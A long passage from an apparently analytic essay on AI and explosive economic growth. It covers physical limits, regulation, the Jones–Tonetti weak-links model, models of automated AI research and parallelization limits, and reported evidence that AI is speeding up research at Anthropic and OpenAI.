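If land became essential and nothing could replace it, its share of income would rise and growth would eventually stop. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that cities and other built-up areas cover about 1.5% of habitable land. Trammell and Korinek note that people use less than one five-thousandth of the energy that reaches the Earth's surface as sunlight. If land and energy use grew in step with output at 30% a year, built-up land would cover all habitable land after about 16 years, and energy use would equal incoming sunlight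 after about 32. These limits leave room for a period of explosive growth, though a short one by historical standards.

Heat could become a problem sooner. A hundredfold rise in energy use from nuclear or fossil sources would warm the planet about as much as doubling atmospheric carbon dioxide. At 30% annual growth, energy use would reach that level in less than eighteen years. Solar power mostly avoids this problem, because the sunlight would have warmed the Earth anyway.

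Binder finds that oil is the only material that would really run short. Producing enough capital for an economy four times as large would use up most of the remaining oil. Switching to electricity would lengthen the doubling time from about 10 months to 17 with nuclear power, or 18 with solar panels and four hours of battery storage. These figures leave out delays and consumption. In the discussion of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a reader objected that four hours of storage is too little for a reliable supply, and Binder agreed.

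Erdil and Besiroglu also use history to estimate how likely a new bottleneck is. Growth has sped up by about one and a half orders of magnitude since the farming era, and one new bottleneck, slow population growth, appeared in that time. A simple statistical rule gives a 40% chance of another bottleneck before growth speeds up by another order of magnitude. They put the risk much lower, because existing evidence suggests β is well above the 0.68 needed for acceleration, and because adding machine workers could bring explosive growth for a time even if a bottleneck appeared. The 40% figure is weak evidence, since it rests on a single past case.

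### Regulation

Governments could limit the training of AI systems or forbid machines from doing certain jobs. Davidson, Binder and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* all give the usual reply that one permissive country would be enough for explosive growth. If a country with 5% of world output grew by 50% a year while the rest of the world grew by 3%, world growth would reach 30% in about nine years.

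Such a country would need chips, minerals and machine tools, and other governments could refuse to sell them. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that the large computing centres behind current AI make it easier to regulate than most technologies. But they expect the cost of training AI to fall until enforcement would require worldwide surveillance. They compare AI to nuclear weapons, which spread despite treaties, rather than nuclear power, which governments managed to restrict.

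Their main historical example is Britain's ban on exporting machinery and on the emigration of skilled workers. Smugglers evaded the ban from the 1780s, and Parliament had abandoned it by the 1840s. This is evidence that one country cannot keep a profitable technology to itself for long, but it is weaker evidence that an agreement among most governments to adopt a technology slowly, because they all fear it, would fail.

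In the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), Samuel Hammond argues that existing laws and property rights could not handle the amount of building that explosive growth would involve. Anyone who forecasts such growth, on his view, is also forecasting that those institutions will give way.

### Slow construction

China has had the fastest sustained growth of any large economy, at about 9.5% a year from 1979 to 2018. Davidson says 30% a year would be only about three times as fast, and notes that some businesses already grow at that pace. Hammond replies that China started poor and could copy richer countries. He compares the jump to 30% to a car going from 60 to 600 miles an hour in four seconds, which would kill the driver, though going from 0 to 60 in that time is harmless.

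The time it takes to build things limits growth more severely as growth gets faster. In a simple model from the third part of Binder's series, capital starts producing only after a delay of T years, so that

g = a × e^(−gT)

where a is the growth rate without the delay. If a is 80% a year, a two-year delay cuts growth to 38%. Making the machines ten times as productive then raises growth only to about 103%, because most of the capital at any moment is still under construction.

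Most factories take one to two years to build, though Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days. The average delay between buying materials and finishing the factory is about half the construction time, because builders buy the materials gradually. Even with a full two-year delay for buildings, output in Binder's detailed model doubles in about 17 months if operation is round-the-clock and none of the output is consumed. Slow construction alone would therefore prevent explosive growth only if delays were much longer than today's.

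Chip factories may be the hardest case. One reader of the series expected them to be the main bottleneck, because chipmaking is complex and its equipment takes a long time to obtain. Binder answered that chips make up too small a share of the capital to matter much, but conceded that the problem might be hidden inside a larger industry in the tables. The doubt remains, because an input can be a tiny share of spending and still delay everything else.

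### Limited demand

Hammond also questions whether there would be enough buyers for the output. People have only 24 hours a day in which to consume, and the very rich already treat some of their possessions more like savings. He expects that if the owners of machines spent all their income on more machines, production would outrun consumption and profits would collapse.

Output could grow a great deal before that happens. Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, a level that growth of 30% a year would take about nine years to reach. Governments might also buy without limit, for example in an arms race.

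People could still end explosive growth early by deciding they had enough, or prevent it by working and investing less as soon as machines made them richer. Trammell and Korinek find that saving would not fall fast enough to stop the acceleration unless people became less and less willing to wait for extra consumption as they got richer. Economists have no data on how people save when returns are 40% a year.

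### Is the result a knife-edge?

Hammond's most technical criticism is that the AK model depends on a number having one precise value, which he argues a forecast should not do. If output is proportional to capital raised to the power β, growth continues forever when β is exactly one. At 0.99 growth eventually fades, and at 1.01 output becomes infinite.

Over a few decades, however, the precise value matters much less. The table assumes that capital initially grows by 45% a year, as in the earlier example, and that there is no technical progress. It shows how fast capital is growing once it has increased a hundredfold.

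| β | Growth of capital after a hundredfold increase |
|---|---|
| 1 | 45% a year |
| 0.95 | 35% a year |
| 0.8 | 15% a year |
| 0.3 | None, because saving no longer covers depreciation |

Explosive growth could therefore last many years if β is slightly below one, but it would end fairly soon if β were 0.8. Technical progress further widens the range of β compatible with explosive growth, since Erdil and Besiroglu's condition for acceleration requires only a β above 0.68.

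Davidson replies that most models of steady exponential growth also need a parameter to have one exact value, often with no obvious reason why it should. He mentions one exception, a 2020 model by the economist Pietro Peretto, in which new firms prevent acceleration by spreading research over more and more products. Hammond relies on the same idea when he says that better ways of making pizza do not help anyone make hamburgers. Davidson doubts the model because it implies that the number of firms grows faster than the population, whereas many markets are becoming more concentrated.

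Hammond has a stronger case for doubting the figure of 0.32 for research, which comes from human researchers in one country. He expects it to fall towards zero without a major breakthrough. He forecasts a dramatic but temporary speedup from AI, and finds it hard to imagine growth staying at 30%. If the figure fell to zero, growth would stop accelerating. But an economy whose machines doubled every two years would still grow by 41% a year, so Hammond's forecast can be right only if machines also reproduce more slowly than Binder calculates or remain unable to do some important work.

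## The weak-links model of Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti

The Stanford economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti think that if machines learn to do most work but not all of it, the remaining tasks will limit production enough to delay any explosion in growth by decades. They call the tasks that hold everything else back weak links. The idea comes partly from Michael Kremer, who published a theory of production in 1993, the same year as his population model. He named the theory after the O-ring, a rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986, however good its other parts were.

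### Why partial automation can leave growth steady

Jones and Tonetti build on Aghion, Jones and Jones's *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2018), which treats AI as the latest stage of a long process of automation. Production requires many tasks, and machines do a share m of them while people do the rest. The elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is below one, so every task is essential.

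When machines take over a task, the people who used to do it can join those working on the remaining tasks. This raises output of exactly the things that were scarce. Labour becomes more productive in proportion to

(1 / (1 − m))^(1/(1−σ))

If machines take over a constant fraction x of the remaining tasks every year, and investment keeps pace, output per worker grows at the constant rate x/(1 − σ). For example, with x at 1.7% and σ at 0.3, growth is 2.4% a year whether machines do a third of all tasks or 99% of them.

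The owners of machines need not end up with nearly all the income in such an economy. As machines multiply, the tasks they do become cheap, and with σ below one people spend a smaller share of their income on them. Each newly automated task raises capital's share of income, while falling prices for the older ones reduce it. The two effects can balance, as they roughly did in the twentieth century. This is Baumol's cost disease again, in which growth depends on what Aghion and colleagues call "essential and yet hard to improve".

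The balance no longer holds if machines take over every task. The economy then grows as in the AK model. If machines also do all the research, the economy meets Erdil and Besiroglu's condition for acceleration, so growth has to speed up.

### What unlimited output of some tasks would be worth

Between these cases lies an economy in which machines become infinitely good at some tasks and never learn the others. The gain in output takes only a few lines to derive. Let X be the output of the tasks that machines take over and R the output of the rest. Total output is

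Y = (X^ρ + R^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

If the first group accounts for a share s of all costs, then X^ρ = s × Y^ρ and R^ρ = (1 − s) × Y^ρ. Now let X become infinite. Because σ is below one, ρ is negative, so X^ρ falls to zero and only the second term remains:

Y_new^ρ = (1 − s) × Y^ρ

Y_new / Y = (1 − s)^(−σ/(1−σ))

If the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.5, unlimited output of tasks that make up a share s of costs would make total output 1/(1 − s) times as large. Software makes up about 2% of the American economy, so free and unlimited software would raise output by about 2%. For tasks that make up 40% of costs, the gain would be 67%. Spread over 20 years, that one-time gain would add about 2.6 percentage points a year to growth, which would then return to its old rate.

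| Share of costs automated | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.005 times | 1.009 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| One-third | 1.11 times | 1.19 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| 40% | 1.14 times | 1.24 times | 1.67 times | 4.6 times |
| 50% | 1.19 times | 1.35 times | 2 times | 8 times |
| 95% | 2.1 times | 3.6 times | 20 times | 8,000 times |

*A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) illustrates such limits with the desktop computer. It now has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times more productive. Computers can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports another of the essay's calculations, in which GDP rises by only 19% when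 AI replaces half of all inputs. That matches the table's figure for a σ of 0.2.

The formula is too pessimistic in one respect, because it leaves output of the remaining tasks unchanged, as if the people whom machines replace produced nothing afterwards. The main example in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) is cognitive work that accounts for a third of GDP, or half of what workers earn. With σ at 0.3, automating it completely raises output by about 19%. If the displaced people moved into the remaining jobs and were as productive there as those already doing them, the workforce in those jobs would double, and the gain would be about 48%. An accountant may not make a good electrician, so the true gain is probably between these two figures.

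### How easily one task can replace another

As the table shows, a forecast can change from modest to enormous depending on σ, which nobody has measured directly. Jones and Tonetti infer it from estimates of the elasticity between capital and labour. When machines get cheaper, firms use more of them for the tasks machines already do and also give them new tasks. The elasticity between capital and labour includes both responses, while σ includes only the first, so σ should be lower.

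Jones and Tonetti cite one recent study that puts the elasticity between capital and labour at 0.5 to 0.7, another that puts it at 0.4 to 0.5, and a literature review that argues for an average of 0.3. They use 0.3 for σ. The estimates Nordhaus considered ran as high as 1.25, so published estimates vary more than this selection suggests.

Their other evidence is the share of American business income that goes to computers. It rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%, even though computing power has grown enormously. One would expect this if σ is below one, because the price of computing then falls faster than its use rises. The figures come from 2024, before much of the recent spending on AI hardware. A rise in the share now would not by itself refute the model, since computers may be taking over more tasks.

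Radiology is a smaller example. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, but Jones notes that there are now more radiologists and they earn more. Reading scans is only part of their job, and faster reading makes the other parts more valuable. Jones expects wages to fall in jobs that AI can do entirely, such as driving for Uber.

A single fixed elasticity of substitution may also be wrong for AI. *AI and Scale* (2026) models the automation of visual tasks, where training a system has a large fixed cost but running it is cheap. In its model, the elasticity between labour and AI starts above one and later falls below one, so machines would replace workers easily at first, but weak links would matter more as automation spread.

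### What automation has done for American growth since 1950

Jones and Tonetti first ask how much automation contributed to past growth. In one sense, it contributed nothing, because a firm hands a task to a machine when the machine becomes as cheap as the worker, so the switch itself saves no money. The gain comes later, as the machine keeps improving much faster than the worker would have.

They therefore split the growth of total factor productivity into two parts:

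TFP growth = b + k × d

Here b is the growth from people getting better at their tasks and from other improvements that affect all tasks. The second part is the extra gain from machines, where k is capital's share of income and d is how many percentage points faster machines' productivity grows than people's.

By Jones and Tonetti's measure, labour in American private business became 2.3% more productive each year from 1950 to 2023. Machines took over about 1.7% of the remaining tasks each year, which with σ at 0.3 accounts for growth of 1.7 / 0.7, or 2.4% a year. That leaves about −0.1% for b. Total factor productivity grew by 1.2% a year and capital's share averaged 35%, so d must have been about 3.6 points.

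These figures are bounds that depend on the assumption that the next tasks to be automated have labour costs at least as high as those of the average remaining task. Jones and Tonetti defend this assumption with Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks that are hard for people tend to be easy for machines. Evolution made people good at walking and seeing but not at long division, so arithmetic was expensive to do by hand and was automated early.

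To measure automation's importance, Jones and Tonetti calculate what would have happened if machines had kept improving but had taken on no new tasks after 1950. The tasks machines already did would have become so cheap that capital's share of income would have fallen almost to zero, and further improvements would hardly have mattered. Productivity growth in private business would have been 87% lower.

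| Sector | Years | Machines' lead over people, in points a year | Productivity growth lost without new automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private business | 1950–2023 | 3.6 | 87% |
| Agriculture | 1950–2021 | 3.2 | 28% |
| Computers and electronics | 1987–2017 | 9.5 | 20% |
| Motor vehicles | 1987–2017 | 5.5 | 57% |
| Retail trade | 1987–2017 | 8.5 | 50% |
| Software and publishing | 1987–2017 | 3.8 | 50% |

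The losses are smaller in most individual industries partly because the experiment stops automation there in 1987, leaving less time for losses to build up. The experiment also assumes that inventors would have kept improving the old machines at the same pace, though they would probably have worked on something else if they couldn't automate anything new.

The weakest part of the evidence is the count of automated tasks. Jones and Tonetti considered hiring research assistants to search the literature, but instead used ChatGPT's Deep Research, an AI tool that searches for sources and writes reports. They asked it to list the essential tasks in each sector and estimate, at roughly ten-year intervals, how far firms had automated each one. Its answers imply that machines did a third of tasks in private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023.

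Nobody has checked those answers against an independent count, and the instructions were rough. Those for car manufacturing told ChatGPT to consider what fraction of farms had automated each task. More seriously, if the true rate of automation was half of ChatGPT's estimate, machines' lead over people in private business falls from 3.6 points to 0.1, and the loss that the method can establish from freezing automation falls from 87% to about 5% or less. In January 2026, Jones and Tonetti called the use of ChatGPT the key "weak link" in their results.

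### Two simulated futures

For the forecast, Jones and Tonetti add an idea production function. The economy spends part of its output on research, which improves machines much faster than it improves people. Better machines take over more tasks, output rises, and more money goes to research. The same weak links slow research, because it uses the same goods as the rest of the economy. Discoveries get harder at nearly the rate Bloom and colleagues estimated, with φ at −2. People get 0.5% better at their tasks each year, a figure Jones and Tonetti chose by introspection.

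Jones and Tonetti use the model to run two simulations that begin in 2020. One assumes that AI continues the pattern of past automation. The other assumes that machines throughout the economy outpace people by as much as they have in the computer industry.

| | AI continues the past | Whole economy like the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' lead over people | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
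| Initial growth of income per person | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Later growth | about 2.5% by 2075 | over 6% by 2030, nearly 10% by 2040 |
| Infinite income | Not this century | About 2060, unless some tasks always need people |

In the first run, income per person in 2060 is only 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant. Daron Acemoglu's estimate for the next ten years is similarly small, at less than 0.1 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year.

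The very long-run outcome depends on whether machines can do the last few tasks. If machines eventually do everything, growth explodes. If 3% of tasks always need people, growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which people improve, and nearly all income goes to workers. In the model run that continues past trends, these futures look the same for about 75 years, so growth over that time would give little indication of which one was coming.

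Weak links delay the explosion in the second run. The full model takes about 40 years to reach infinity, while a simple equation with the same initial growth and strength of feedback takes about 23. But the run already fails to match the 2020s, since American output per person grew by about 1.8% a year from 2019 to 2024, less than half the simulation's starting rate. If the same path began in 2026, it would reach infinity in the mid-2060s.

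Both runs cover income per person in the United States. Jones and Tonetti do not model the rest of the world, where poorer countries could grow faster for a time by adopting existing machines.

### How the numbers changed between drafts

The figures above come from Version 0.4 of the paper, dated 29 March 2026. Version 0.3 came out in January, and Jones has since presented newer simulations. A July blog post cites a later draft, which uses a σ of 0.2.

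| | January 2026 | March 2026 | Since May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Machines' lead over people | at least 5 points | at least 3 points | |
| Productivity growth lost without new automation | essentially all | 87% | |
| Extra income by 2060 if AI continues the past | 19% | 13% | 15% |
| Growth in 2040 in the fast run | no such run | 9.6% | 13% |

The basic account stayed the same through these changes, but the estimate of automation's contribution did not settle quickly. At a talk in February, the two economists attributed around half of past growth to automation, according to Balsinde (2026), in *Past Automation and Future AI*.

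The drafts also differ on whether growth eventually explodes if AI continues past trends. This depends on Φ, the percentage by which a lasting 1% rise in total output eventually raises output per person by paying for more research. If Φ is above one, each round of growth causes a larger one. Φ was above one in the January draft but 0.95 in the March draft, so growth there levels off in the distant future, though at 19% a year.

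The March value assumes that capital receives about 36% of income in the long run. The draft's formula for that share is 1/(μ(1 − σ)), where μ describes how quickly machines' abilities fall off on harder tasks. That gives 41% when μ is 3.46 and σ is 0.3. To get 36%, σ would have to be 0.2. A share of 41% would put Φ at about 1.1, so growth would explode after all. The next few decades would look almost the same either way, but the model cannot show whether past patterns eventually lead to an explosion.

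### Machines that learn any task

The simplest objection is that automation will be much faster than before. Peter McCluskey, who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, expects robots to match a typical person at general physical work by about 2030, and growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. Jones and Tonetti say people will probably keep doing some tasks for decades, such as rewiring a renovated building or running a kindergarten class. McCluskey thinks that by about 2030 AI will outperform people at whichever of these tasks growth requires.

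His reason is that AI changed about a decade ago from systems that each learned a single task to systems that can apply what they learn to many tasks. Automation was slow in the past because people had to design a new machine for each job. A general-purpose robot can be trained for a new task without a new invention. The data behind the model end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much of this change.

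Under the steady-growth formula, with σ at 0.3 and people improving by 0.5% a year, growth of 30% a year requires machines to take over about 18% of the remaining tasks each year, more than ten times the historical rate. The tasks left to people would halve about every four years instead of every forty. Capital would also have to grow by about 30% a year, so the limits on how fast industry can copy itself would still apply.

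McCluskey adds that σ stops mattering once people are no longer the weak links. This is right for labour, because the formula's ceiling disappears when machines can do everything, but σ would still matter for any other essential input. Conversable Economist points out that AI won't create more land or natural resources, and that slow organisational and political change can also be a weak link. McCluskey expects limits such as energy to slow growth after 2030.

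He also argues that if some tasks resist automation, such as sport or the care of people with dementia, they won't be ones that industry needs to expand. This is a good argument about the number of factories but a weaker one about GDP, because if almost all manufactured goods become very cheap, people may spend most of their money on care and sport. Measured growth would then depend mainly on those.

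### Redesigned tasks and better-aimed research

The model's list of tasks never changes. Jones and Tonetti treat new methods as better ways of doing old tasks, so a farmer tills the soil by hand, then with an ox and plough, then with a satellite-guided tractor. They avoid adding new tasks because, when every task is essential, a longer list could reduce output. They accept that some tasks, such as repairing a computer, are new. They also tried a version with new kinds of goods, but it was much more complicated and gave many of the same predictions.

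Firms can also remove a task altogether. In the model, this removes a weak link, because a task that nobody needs any more is equivalent to one that machines do for free. Past automation may have included a good deal of this, but the measurements cannot show it because ChatGPT was asked for tasks that existed both in 1950 and today. The arrangement of tasks also matters. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) find that firms are more likely to give a step to AI if AI also does the steps next to it, and that the gains depend on both the number of such steps and how they cluster.

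In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) also objects that economists could have built the January draft's model ten years ago. He thinks it is reasonable for measuring past automation, but unlikely for that reason to persuade anyone who thinks recent AI is different.

In the model, each new idea improves machines on all tasks according to a fixed pattern. Coey expects companies to aim research at the weak links because that is most profitable. They surely will, but they had the same incentive after 1950, and the historical rate of automation already reflects the results of that research. AI would change the forecast only if it made research easier to target. That is plausible, but it hasn't been measured.

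Coey also doubts that the idea production function will stay the same. If AI helps scientists find and combine earlier work, φ should rise. In the March calibration for private business, a rise from −2 to −1 would lift Φ from 0.95 to about 1.4, enough for growth to explode. But under the simple equation used above, growth starting at 2% would still take nearly 120 years to reach infinity. A moderate improvement in research would therefore not cause an explosion this century unless machines also took over tasks faster.

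Coey also complains that the model does not separate research on AI from other research, so it cannot represent AI systems that speed up their own development. He would add digital workers, whose numbers can grow through investment, and tasks that people and machines do together. In the present model, better computers make a person's work more valuable only by making other tasks cheap, never by making the person better at their own task. Coey acknowledges that suggesting such changes is much easier than building a model with them.

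### What Jones accepts

The March draft came out 18 days after Coey's post and added the run based on the computer industry, which wasn't in the January draft. This run partly answers the complaint about relying on the past, because it allows for a large break from past trends. But even this fast run keeps the fixed list of tasks and the assumption that the last few are the hardest for machines.

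Jones had already accepted much of the case for faster growth. In *AI and Economic Growth*, a talk at the San Francisco Fed, Jones (2025) said that AI might automate most cognitive work within a decade and that he could not see where the argument for much faster growth had to fail. He called growth staying on its 2% trend the worst case. He admitted that spending much of his career explaining why American growth has been so steady probably biases him towards caution.

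Jones's remaining disagreement with people like McCluskey is mostly about how quickly AI will change the economy. Electricity and computers took about fifty years to do so, and driverless cars are still spreading more than twenty years after the US government's 2005 race for them. In his May 2026 slides, Jones concludes that growth could explode "but slowly", and that AI will change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020. He thinks the dangers could arrive before the benefits, because improving the whole chain takes a long time, while breaking one link can do great harm.

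## Models in which automated research speeds up growth

In Jones and Tonetti's model, the tasks that slow production also slow research. Other economists start with research, especially AI research, which the leading AI companies already do partly with their own systems. If software can do researchers' work, improving it has the same effect as adding researchers, who can then improve the software again. This loop could run quickly because it doesn't require new factories. But each improvement may be harder to find than the last, so the loop won't necessarily accelerate.

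### When self-improving software accelerates

Let A be the quality of AI software, measured by how much work it can do on a given stock of chips. Progress follows the idea production function, dA/dt = R^λ × A^φ. Once AI does all the research, doubling A doubles the number of AI researchers that the same chips can run, so research effort R rises in step with A. Apart from a constant, the equation becomes

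dA/dt = A^(λ+φ)

and dividing by A gives a growth rate of

A^(λ+φ−1)

Growth accelerates if λ + φ is above one. If the sum is exactly one, software improves at a constant rate. If it is below one, progress slows even though the number of AI researchers keeps rising.

Suppose software takes a year to double when AI takes over the research, and λ is 0.8. If φ is 0.5, λ + φ is 1.3 and each doubling takes 19% less time than the one before. If φ is −0.1, the sum is 0.7 and each doubling takes 23% more time.

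| λ + φ | First doubling | First five doublings | First ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1 year | 3.4 years | 4.7 years |
| 1 | 1 year | 5 years | 10 years |
| 0.7 | 1 year | 7.9 years | 30 years |

In the top row, software becomes infinitely good after 5.3 years. In the bottom row, the feedback loop fades, but software still becomes a thousand times better within 30 years.

Forecasters can use historical data to estimate whether λ + φ is above one for a given technology. When growth is steady, technology improves λ/(1 − φ) times as fast as research effort grows, and this ratio is above one exactly when λ + φ is. Forecasters can therefore check whether the technology has improved faster than the research effort going into it has grown.

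The figures from Bloom and colleagues point to acceleration from automated research in chips but not in the whole economy. Transistor counts grew about 5 times as fast as the research effort behind them, while American productivity grew only 0.32 times as fast as research effort. Research productivity fell in both cases, so a fall alone does not rule out acceleration.

### Feedback between research sectors

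AI software also depends on other technologies. Better chips can run more AI researchers, and a richer economy can pay for more chips. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), by Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek, models these links as a network of research sectors, in which progress or automation in one sector makes research in the others more productive. In the paper, "explosive" means any superexponential growth, including growth well below 30% a year.

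The model has two feedback loops. In the technological loop, sectors speed up one another's research. In the economic loop, which is the one in Jones and Tonetti's model, higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes superexponential if the loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns to ideas.

A two-sector example, with illustrative numbers that do not come from the paper's calibration, shows how the technological loop can cross that line. Suppose AI does all software research, and each lasting 1% rise in research effort eventually improves software by 0.8%. A 1% improvement in software then leads to another of 0.8%, then 0.64%, and so on. The loop dies out, and the improvements total 5%, including the first 1%.

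If AI also does 5% of chip research, the 5% improvement in software raises chip research effort by 0.25%. If chips respond to research as strongly as they did under Moore's law, by 5% for each 1% of extra effort, this improves them by 1.25%. Those chips run more AI systems, which do a little more chip research, bringing the total improvement in chips to about 1.7%. With 1.7% more AI researchers, software improves by another 1.3%. That is more than the original 1%, so each round is larger than the last, although neither sector would accelerate alone. If AI did only 3% of chip research, software would improve by another 0.7% instead, and growth would fade.

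Davidson and colleagues calibrate a simple simulation to trends in AI progress. If AI does all software research and 5% of research in other sectors, the simulation reaches a singularity within six years. The result does not give a calendar date, because the six years start from the assumed automation.

The result depends on how strongly each sector responds to research, how much it benefits from progress in the others, and how much of its research AI can do. Bottlenecks also matter, but Davidson and colleagues find that the result still holds if AI takes over tasks fast enough. They and Jones and Tonetti disagree largely about how fast that will happen. In Jones and Tonetti's fast simulation, machines take over tasks more gradually, and the explosion takes about 40 years.

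Full automation of software research is still an assumption. Progress at OpenAI is fast, but people are still central to its research. The company's *Research acceleration* estimates how often agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, succeed at its research work. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated success rate rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded at 79% of the work of monitoring training runs, but only 25% of writing code to run finished models efficiently.

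The economic loop would probably be weak at first. Software makes up about 2% of the American economy, so a 1% improvement in ordinary software adds only about 0.02% to output. The loop would be stronger if AI could do a large share of other work, or if investors paid for research before it produced extra output.

### How many researchers can work at once

In these models, technology can advance at any speed, given enough researchers. Philip Trammell, who wrote the review with Korinek and now heads economics at Epoch AI, thinks this is implausible. Two identical factories make twice as many goods as one, but two research teams that make the same discovery produce only one idea. More researchers help only if they can divide the work into different useful parts and combine the results.

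In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) gives the example of a factory that makes robots. No number of engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes with today's tools, because they have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably over several rounds. A good enough computer simulation of the factory would let them run more tests at once, and Trammell calls such tools parallelization technology. In his model, the scarcer of raw research inputs and parallelization technology limits effective research.

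He sees two constraints on AI research. Some experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones, and extra chips do not shorten that sequence, although faster chips could. A million AI researchers would also need to learn from one another's results and avoid duplicating work.

Trammell distinguishes three cases. If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as research inputs grow, the usual result still holds. If it improves more slowly than research inputs grow but faster than technology in general, growth still explodes, but later. If it improves just fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automating research may raise the growth rate without making growth accelerate forever.

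The table gives an example of each. It assumes that λ and φ are both 0.5, that research inputs grow 1.5 times as fast as technology after automation, and that technology's first doubling takes a year.

| Speed of parallelization technology, relative to technology in general | Rise in growth rate with each doubling of technology | Years until technology is infinite |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 19% | 6.3 |
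| 1.2 times | 7% | 15 |
| The same | None | Never |

Trammell thinks the constraint has seldom mattered, because the world has usually been short of researchers. AI systems may also be easier to coordinate than people, since every copy can start with the same knowledge, and copies can share code and records without years of training. He expects this to bring a large one-time increase in how many can usefully work together, but there would still be a limit, and a fast-growing population of AI researchers could reach it.

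Automation could also speed up research without requiring more researchers. Each AI system may become better at choosing which ideas to pursue. Copies of today's systems tend to share biases, but Trammell expects developers to learn to make the copies more varied than a human team.

Nobody has measured how fast parallelization technology improves. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents a fixed period to work on the same well-defined problem, such as making NanoGPT, a small open-source language model, more efficient to train. Researchers could see how large a group can get before additional agents start duplicating work, and whether better coordination tools raise that limit. They would have to separate the effect of crowding from the tendency of ideas to get harder to find.

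METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran a related test on NanoGPT in July 2026. Six AI models, each with up to $10,000 to spend, tried to speed up training from a version that volunteers had already made more than 20 times as fast, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. The best two achieved gains of about 1% and 1.5%, whereas METR estimated that people could gain 1% for about $2,500. Stronger models have come out since. METR varied spending but not the number of agents working together, so the test does not distinguish between Trammell's cases.

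### Computing power for experiments

AI researchers also need chips on which to test their ideas, and software cannot copy chips. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt uses a simple formula for this, which Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, applies to the company that makes the Claude models:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45

If research labour rises tenfold while computing power for experiments stays the same, progress becomes 3.5 times as fast. If both rise tenfold, progress becomes ten times as fast.

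Replacing R^λ in the idea production function with the formula changes the condition for acceleration. If AI labour grows in step with software but computing power is fixed, growth accelerates only if φ is above 0.45. If computing power for experiments also grows in step, φ only has to be above zero. Better software can reduce the computing power a given experiment needs, which is similar to having more chips. That helps less if researchers need ever larger experiments to learn anything about the best models.

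The strongest evidence against a serious bottleneck comes from METR's 11-week study of research at Anthropic. METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would stop further progress. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic's scores on a combined index of AI benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (recursive self-improvement) reports METR's best guess that AI caused about 80% of the speedup.

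Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's evaluators disclose in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed most of the evidence they found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. The blogger thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the deletions include the analysis of bottlenecks.

Tadepalli puts AI's share of the speedup lower, at less than 50%. If AI makes researchers more productive, a company has good reason to buy more computing power for their experiments, and that extra computing power accounts for part of the gain. For example, if labour and computing power grow equally, labour accounts for 55% of the combined gain under Greenblatt's formula, and 55% of METR's 80% is 44%.

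METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speedup. This doesn't contradict Tadepalli, who is concerned with the compute researchers use to test ideas before they train the finished model. One could also credit AI with that experimental compute, since AI made it worth buying. But the distinction matters for a forecast, because a company can't double its chips as quickly as it can copy its software.

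Surveys of researchers differ widely on how much AI helps. Anthropic staff using its best internal model told METR that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. By Greenblatt's formula, that would make progress 3.9 times as fast with no extra computing power, about twice the measured speedup. Staff may overestimate their gains, and they had used the newest model for only part of the year. In METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa derived a lower figure from Anthropic's report that each contributor merges eight times as much code per day as before AI. He argued that, under standard economic assumptions, this implies that agents make individual researchers more than twice as productive.

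OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answers were 30% of their team's computing power or 40% of its staff. By Greenblatt's formula, losing that much computing power would slow progress by 15%, and losing that many staff would slow it by 24%. This implies that agents make research about 17% to 32% faster, much less than a doubling. The survey suggests that computing power is valuable but not so scarce that agents need more of it to be useful. These answers are also opinions, and they come from a different company than the one METR studied.

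### The 2026 fall in pretraining loss

In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which uses a measure of progress that depends less on opinions. Pretraining teaches a language model to predict text, and the model's loss measures how badly it then predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. Pachocki reports that on OpenAI's own code, GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, had a loss of about 0.99, and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model with a loss of about 0.76 began to solve open mathematical problems that OpenAI's researchers had spent years thinking about.

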